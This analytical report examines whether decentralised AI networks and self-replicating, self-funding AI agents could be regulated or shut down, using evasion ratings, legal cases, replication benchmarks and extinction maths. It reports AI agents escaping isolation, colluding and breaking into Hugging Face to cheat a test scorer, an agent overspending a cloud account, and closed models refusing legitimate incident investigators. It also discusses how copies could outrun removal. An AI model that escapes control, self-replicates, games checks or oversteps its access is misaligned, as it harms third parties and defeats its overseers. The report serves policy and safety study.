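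Bittensor survived a deliberate cut in December 2025, when its rules halved the number of new tokens it issues each day from 7,200 to 3,600. The network still took in $43 million in the following quarter. Wu also points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google subsidised their cloud services in the early years. But Bittensor's users knew the halving was coming and could still sell their tokens afterwards, so an exchange ban would be a much harsher test.

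BeeNet has no token. It credits node owners with 70% of what customers pay, in units that its operator issues and records, so the operator alone could stop all payments to node owners.

AI agents that use blockchains mostly pay in *stablecoins*, digital currencies that keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The most popular among agents is USDC. Its issuer, Circle, can freeze the USDC at any address, as it did with Tornado Cash's addresses in 2022. Bitcoin has no issuer who could do this, but its large price swings make it awkward for paying bills.

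Unpaid volunteers don't have these weaknesses, but people who own useful equipment tend to use it for whatever pays most. Wu found that eleven publicly traded Bitcoin mining companies had committed about 2,700 megawatts of power to AI. Their mining chips can't run AI models, so they mostly lease out their buildings, cooling and grid connections, and their biggest customers include Microsoft and Amazon. A decentralised AI network has to compete with what customers like these pay.

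A graphics card at home also needs an internet connection. SentinelLABS says that the measures cloud companies can take often don't exist for home machines. But a household's internet provider can disconnect the household, and it could also block the relays that some networks depend on. In Lin and Zhang's design, each home node connects outward to a relay, which sends it work. Blocking a relay's address would cut off every node behind it until those nodes found another relay.

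American internet providers currently have little reason to do this on their own. The US Supreme Court recently found that one of them, Cox, was not responsible for customers who pirated music over its service, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). The government would probably need a court order or a new law to make them do it.

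### Twenty ways to govern inference

In September 2026, Ansari published the most systematic survey of what regulators could do once a model is running. Of the twenty mechanisms it covers, six monitor use, for example by counting the tokens in each request. Seven verify what a system is doing, and seven enforce limits, for instance by filtering answers, restricting where a model runs or suspending a customer.

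For fifteen of the twenty mechanisms, at least one major company already offers the underlying technology. A regulator could therefore require these mechanisms soon, but they might not work against someone trying to evade them. For this reason, Ansari rated each mechanism separately against people in different positions and with different resources. The table shows how many of the twenty mechanisms were adequate in the cases most relevant here.

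| Who is trying to evade control | Few resources | Moderate resources | Resources of a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user of somebody else's service | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| A deployer, who runs the service | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Seventeen mechanisms were inadequate against a state that deploys models itself, and three gave partial protection: a trusted execution environment's proof of what code is running, signed records of an agent's use of tools, and limits on the number of requests. The others fail mainly because they depend on a company's cooperation, and a state with its own data centre can leave out the filters and keep no records.

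A volunteer with a graphics card can do the same, so the figure of nine for deployers with few resources is probably too optimistic for volunteers. Ansari based the ratings on services run by large companies and treats private machines as a gap in their coverage. If someone runs an open-weight model at home without joining a network, no shared system can monitor it, and the only controls left are on the hardware.

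Regulatory coverage is also weak when a single inference runs on nodes in different countries. Suppose a node in France holds a model's first layers and a node in Brazil holds the rest. France can require a licence to run the model, but the French node can't run it alone, and the French authorities can't inspect the Brazilian one. Ansari expects licensing and geographical limits to be much less effective in such cases.

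These ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second person checked how ready seven of the mechanisms were, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on the other two, but did not check the ratings in the table. Still, the reason for the zero is simple enough that another researcher would be unlikely to reach a very different result.

### Tornado Cash and its developers

Most of these measures need a legal order at some point, and an order has to name somebody or something. The US Treasury tried to get round this in August 2022 by putting Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, on its sanctions list. Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) explains that the listing included the mixer's website address and certain cryptocurrency wallets, and barred Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury didn't have to find an operator, because the sanctions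 restricted everyone else.

Six Tornado Cash users sued over the sanctions, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them on 26 November 2024. Its main point was that contracts nobody can change are not "property" under the sanctions laws, according to Levin, McDonald and colleagues in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions*. The developers had permanently given up control of the code, so nobody could alter it or stop other people from using it, as BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* explains. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Fights for Acquittal in Court*.

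The ruling would probably do little for a distributed AI network. A graphics card is property in the sense that the court said the contracts were not, because its owner can stop anyone else from using it. The Treasury could list the wallets of people who run nodes, or the companies that host them. BCLP also thinks that the court's reasoning would not protect networks whose organisers keep some control. If so, it would not protect BeeNet, whose operator assigns the jobs, or probably OpenTela, whose maintainers decide which software may join.

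The government has meanwhile continued to prosecute one of the developers, Roman Storm. In August 2025 a jury convicted him on one charge, related to transmitting money, but could not agree on two others, money laundering and evading sanctions. His retrial on those two is due to begin on 26 April 2027. The Block reported that in late August 2026 the judge had still not decided whether to acquit him. He faces up to 40 years in prison if convicted on both. The first charge carries up to five more years, according to the DeFi Education Fund, a cryptocurrency lobby group that supports him.

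Even when the authorities can't lawfully sanction the code, they can still prosecute the person who wrote it. If an AI network had no operator, prosecutors might well indict its main programmers first. A bipartisan bill proposed in Congress in February 2026 would protect developers from prosecution over code that other people misuse.

The law is less uncertain when a service has an operator. Prosecutors had to show that Roman Sterlingov ran Bitcoin Fog, another mixer. The appeals court in Washington has since upheld his conviction, and Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that it accepted the forensic evidence linking him to the service. The hard part in that case was identifying the operator, whereas the dispute in Storm's is over how much responsibility a programmer has for software he doesn't control.

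### The EU's AI Act and an American bill

The European Union's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the *provider*, roughly the company that develops a model and offers it in Europe. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

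The Act exempts developers who publish open-weight models under a free and open licence from preparing some of the technical documents that other providers must. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took a little over half that many. The Commission can still decide that a model below the threshold poses such a risk.

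If a network without an operator were serving Kimi to Europeans, the Commission would address its order to Kimi's developer, Moonshot. Moonshot could pay a fine and take down its own copy of the weights, but it couldn't stop the nodes. Node owners who haven't changed the model much are generally not its providers, so these powers mostly wouldn't apply to them. Anyone who ran a public website for the network would be an easier target, because they might count as the provider of an AI system in their own right.

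US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It has not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI.

A ban like this is easiest to enforce against a laboratory, because it has managers and a building. If volunteers were already running a banned model, an order against whoever trained it would come too late to stop the copies. The government would then have to name each node owner, or the companies that host and connect the nodes. It could do so only if the final law covered running a banned system as well as building one. Enforcing such orders would be a manageable police operation with 63 nodes in the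 country, but much harder with 16,000.

### One willing country

People who think a distributed network can survive all this can reasonably reply that laws stop at borders, so a network may need only one country to tolerate it.

The Ollama figures give this some support. If the United States shut every open server on its territory, 78% of all the open servers counted would remain. If China did the same, about half would still be left.

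A model split over many machines is more fragile. Take the 63 cards again, with three holding each of the model's 21 stages, and suppose that they are distributed among countries at random in the same proportions as the Ollama servers. A stage is lost if all three of its cards are in countries that ban the network. If the banning countries have a share *b* of the cards, the chance that every stage survives is

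(1 − b³)^21

A ban in the United States alone gives a *b* of 0.22 and a chance of about 81%. Adding a ban in China raises *b* to 0.51 and lowers the chance to 5%. The system might still recover, because the owners of the 31 or so remaining cards could rearrange the layers if they found a copy of the missing ones.

A network could also move most of its nodes to a friendly country, which would make a model split across them run faster. But that country's government could then shut down most of the network by itself. It might protect the network for years to earn money or annoy a rival, and then give it up in a trade deal.

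The country would also need more than a willingness to ignore foreign orders. Ansari cites work by Hawkins and colleagues that separates three kinds of control over computing, based on where the machines are, where the hosting company is from, and where the chip designer is from. A data centre in a small state might belong to an American company and contain American chips. The US government could then put pressure on the company, or block the sale of replacements when the chips wore out. China is much better placed than most countries, since it has its own large hosting companies and publishes many of the best open models.

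A real country with its own power stations and internet cables would be harder to isolate than Sealand was. Its network would still lose many foreign users if their governments told internet providers to block it, although those willing to route their traffic through a third country could probably get answers.

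## Whether AI agents can keep themselves running

A Bitmessage message stays in a node's storage until it expires, and people have to keep the network running. An agent that could earn money and rent its own servers might keep itself running, which would make it harder to stop than a messaging network.

### Four properties and four levels

Qu and colleagues call an agent of this kind *self-sovereign*. By their definition it has four properties:

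- *Operational independence*: it works without a person supervising it in real time.
- *Resource autonomy*: it obtains and spends enough money and computing to keep going, without a fixed sponsor.
- *Persistence*: it can move, copy or restart itself on other machines, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- *Adaptive capability*: it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools when its surroundings change.

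An agent can have some of these properties without the others, so Qu and colleagues describe four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks, using accounts and computing that a sponsor provides | The sponsor stops the program or revokes its passwords |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Holds its own money and earns enough to cover its costs | The host shuts down its machine, however much money it has |
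| 3. Replication-persistent | Starts copies of itself on other hosts without human help | Others remove copies faster than new ones start, or conditions change and it can't adapt |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also rewrites its own strategies, tools and code | Others still have to remove copies faster than new ones start, but the agent can change tactics in response |

Most agents today are at level 1, and Qu and colleagues accept that nobody has yet built one at level 4. The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most for shutdown, because a level 2 agent's sealed keys protect its money but not the one machine it runs on.

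An agent that copies itself may also have an owner who can cut off its money. If all the copies share one wallet with their developer, the developer can stop them by emptying it. Each copy could instead keep a private wallet and pass on only its surplus, so the developer would still earn money but could not stop the copies this way. Qu and colleagues expect both arrangements to appear before agents that keep everything they earn, because developers usually want a return.

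### Whether an agent can pay its own way

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected income at least covers its costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, such as a week. Its costs over the same period are for running the model (C_inf), using other companies' tools (C_tool), renting computers and storage (C_cloud), paying cryptocurrency transaction fees (C_tx) and repeating failed attempts (C_retry).

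Qu and colleagues mention a developer who reported that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention MiniMax M2.5, a model that its makers say costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with that income and cost would have about $32 a week left for everything else. This example is generous because it combines two unrelated reports. The posts earned only about ten cents each, and many agents doing the same thing would soon compete for the same readers.

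Until recently, AI agents could not do most better-paid work. In the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test that used real freelance projects such as architectural design, even leading agents successfully completed only about 2.5% of the projects. Agents have improved a great deal since, so that figure is probably far too low now. But an agent can complete a job and still lose money. When Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026, no comprehensive test measured both an agent's income and its costs.

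An AI agent needs a regular surplus or a large reserve to keep running, because its income varies from week to week. If it only breaks even on average, it will eventually have a run of bad weeks long enough to empty its wallet.

A reserve can last a long time if the agent is cheap to run. The chatbot Truth Terminal, for example, had $17,485 under management at the end of November 2025. At a dollar an hour, that would pay for about two years of operation with no income.

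That figure comes from *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026), a study of whether cryptocurrency agents really manage money by themselves. One of the three researchers is at IC3, a cryptocurrency research initiative, and the other two are at Pantera Capital, which invests in cryptocurrencies. They started with more than 1,900 cryptocurrency projects that advertised AI, narrowed these to 1,035 trading or investment agents and examined ten closely.

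Only three of the ten were actively trading pooled money. Four had public wallets, so anyone could see their transactions, but Yu and colleagues could not tell whether an agent or a person had started them. A person could have been approving every trade. The developers of ElizaOS, a popular program for building such agents, told the researchers that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight.

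Yu and colleagues chose the ten projects to cover different kinds and favoured the largest of each kind, so three in ten is not an estimate for the whole market. Their data also end in November 2025, and newer models may trade better. Still, projects that call their agents autonomous have often given outsiders no way to check the claim.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey with many authors from IC3, lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency. It leaves the question of which of these dangers are realistic to further research. That seems right, since the agents that might provide evidence are so hard to inspect.

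### The race between copying and removal

At level 3, the survival of any one copy matters less than the survival of the *lineage*, meaning the agent and all its copies. Qu and colleagues argue that a lineage persists in practice when

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

New copies have to start faster than others remove them. Standard population mathematics shows that this isn't quite enough.

Suppose that each copy starts new ones at an average rate λ, that others remove each copy at an average rate μ, and that what happens to one copy has no effect on the rest. Let *q* be the chance that a lineage with a single copy eventually dies out. Either somebody removes that copy before it starts another, which has probability μ/(λ + μ), or it starts a second copy first, which has probability λ/(λ + μ). If there are two copies, the lineage dies out only if both of their lines do, and the chance of that is q².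 So

q = μ/(λ + μ) + q² × λ/(λ + μ)

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = μ/λ. If λ is greater than μ, the answer is μ/λ. Otherwise the lineage is certain to die out. A lineage with *n* copies dies out only if all *n* lines do, so for λ greater than μ its chance of dying out is

(μ/λ)^n

If λ = 1.2 and μ = 1, copies start 20% faster than they are removed. This meets Qu and colleagues' condition, but a lineage with one copy still has an 83% chance of dying out. The chance is 16% with ten copies and about 1% with 25.

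An early response is therefore much more effective than a late one. Removing nine of only ten copies would raise the chance of extinction from 16% to 83%, but removing 900 of a thousand would make almost no difference, because the remaining hundred would be nearly certain to recover.

Hosts and governments can also try to slow the copying. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated renting and requiring proof that a human is involved. In the example, cutting λ by a sixth, from 1.2 to 1, would make extinction certain.

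An agent that is certain to die out can still last a long time. Suppose each copy runs for an average of one week before someone removes it, and starts new copies at an average rate of 0.9 a week. The expected number of copies would take about 69 weeks to fall from a thousand to one, and the agent could do a lot of harm in that time.

Both rates would also change in practice. At 1.2 new copies and one removal a week, the expected number of copies would double every three and a half weeks, and they would soon compete for the same customers and cheap servers. Hosts would presumably get better at recognising them. A lineage that grows quickly at first may therefore level off or shrink.

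### Copies that fail together

The formula's least realistic assumption is that copies fail independently. Copies of one agent are likely to run the same model, take payment the same way and have the same bugs.

Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that an event ends every copy at once. The lineage then has at most a 54% chance of lasting a year, however many copies there are. The event might be a developer closing access to a model that all the copies use, as Anthropic had to do with Fable 5. It might also be the freezing of a digital currency, or an attack on a flaw that every copy shares.

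Income can disappear everywhere at once too. Qu and colleagues say that most cryptocurrency agents depend on a single source of income, usually the sale of AI agents' tokens. According to Yu and colleagues, the total market value of these tokens peaked in January 2025 and had fallen by 88–99% by mid-2025. Holders of the tokens in that study lost a total of $191.7 million, which may make later agents harder to fund.

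Spore.fun, whose agents compete with one another, is the closest thing to an experiment with level 3. Its five generations show that agents can have descendants if people build a platform for it. They don't show whether agents could reproduce faster than people removed them, because that depends on how many agents started and stopped, and nobody seems to have tried hard to remove them. One of its developers also described a kill switch that ties an agent's survival to the price of its token, so a crash like the one in 2025 could have shut down many of the agents in the same few weeks.

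Qu and colleagues reply that an agent can spread its copies over several providers and countries. They conclude that central control affects "prevalence, not existence", meaning it can make such agents rarer but can't rule them out. They add that a few agents could still matter, as early computer viruses and botnets did.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks control will prevent every such agent. But spreading out costs money, and an agent that barely covers its costs on the cheapest host may not be able to afford a second. It would also need several models that work equally well, or an open-weight model it can run on rented machines.

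A level 4 agent could rewrite its copies' code to make them less alike, so that a single flaw would not wipe them all out. Qu and colleagues concede that agents that modify themselves can lose abilities they already had, and an agent that spread a bad update to all its copies could wipe out its own lineage.

### Tests of replication

AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tests whether models have the skills they would need to copy themselves. Its RepliBench evaluation separately scores parts of the job, such as obtaining computing power. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. This standard is lenient, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts would meet it.

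According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but AISI has seen this improvement only in controlled, simplified environments. Completing a whole job is also harder than completing its parts. An agent that succeeds at each of five steps 60% of the time will complete all five in a row only about 8% of the time, unless it can retry failed steps.

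Identity checks were one of the main obstacles to AI agents keeping themselves running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, says that models could not reliably pass the checks that cloud companies use before renting out computers. Better models won't necessarily remove this obstacle, because it also depends on the companies' rules. It would matter less if many hosts accepted cryptocurrency without asking who was paying.

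Newer models are much better at the technical part. In tests published in May 2026, Air and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 set up a working copy of an open-weight model on another machine in 81% of the runs it didn't refuse, compared with 6% for a Claude model released nine months earlier. The machines were deliberately easy targets with no defences. Claude was copying another model rather than itself, because it has no access to its own weights. The best open-weight model they tested copied itself in 33% of runs. The 81% and 33% figures would probably be higher with the models available now.

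Models that can replicate themselves do not necessarily try to. AISI found no evidence that models released up to October 2025 had tried to do so spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite experiments in which models did try, for example after researchers told the models they would be replaced. In their own tests, Air and colleagues instructed the models to replicate.

### Who stopped the agents in 2026

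On 9 May 2026, an AI agent applied to join DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet equipment. The agent's operator wanted an index of the network and had given the agent a key to an Amazon cloud account. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reports that the agent rented far more computing than the job was worth, while some of the hobbyists tried to catch it in traps designed to waste a bot's time. The operator shut it down after 24 hours and got a bill for $6,531.30.

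This was a level 1 agent, and its operator could stop it because it depended on his program and his account. The key was due to expire the following week anyway. An agent that spent at the same rate from its own wallet would also have gone bankrupt without anyone having to stop it. If this one ran up the whole bill in those 24 hours, it was spending about $270 an hour, which would have used up Truth Terminal's two-year reserve in less than three days.

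A much more capable group of agents got out of OpenAI's control in July. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, many of which were impossible to solve in the intended way. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

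Part of the attack ended without anyone intervening. By the morning of 12 July many of the agents' runs had finished, including those of all the main coordinators Wijk and colleagues identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The agents had also found little that helped them with the scorer.

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems by revoking the stolen passwords and access keys, rebuilding the affected machines and closing the flaw that had let the agents in (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). This locked the agents out but did not shut them down, because they were running on OpenAI's computers.

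OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time, but it didn't know that they were attacking another company. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says that OpenAI learned of the attack about a week after the breach. It had also missed earlier chances to stop the agents. OpenAI's technical report says that on 27 June its staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 and 6 July, staff revoked the agents' passwords and blocked the route they had been using. The tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents had found another way out.

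On 19 July a monitoring tool raised a new alert. OpenAI halted the tests and the next day found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family and secured the weights. Six days later it found and shut down another version still running.

OpenAI stopped these agents without anyone's help because it controlled the hardware and the weights, and the agents never moved their models to other machines. But the agents went unnoticed for weeks, which is worrying because the removal rate μ is close to zero until someone realises there is something to remove. Agents that had been renting their own servers could have used those weeks to multiply.

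Stopping every copy may not be enough either. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model used material that earlier agents had left in storage to regain high-level access to the company's systems. They could carry on from where the earlier agents had stopped. OpenAI had to clean up its storage and rebuild some of its systems as well as shut down the models.

The agents don't seem to have been trying to survive. OpenAI (2026) says that they were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said that the agent had done what it was asked, by cheating, and had not "gone rogue". Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the others could learn from the results. An agent whose main goal was to stay online would not do this. But an agent told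 to stay online might pursue that goal just as stubbornly.

AI can also speed up removal. Hugging Face used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. The closed models it tried first had rejected its requests because their safeguards could not distinguish its investigators from attackers. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.
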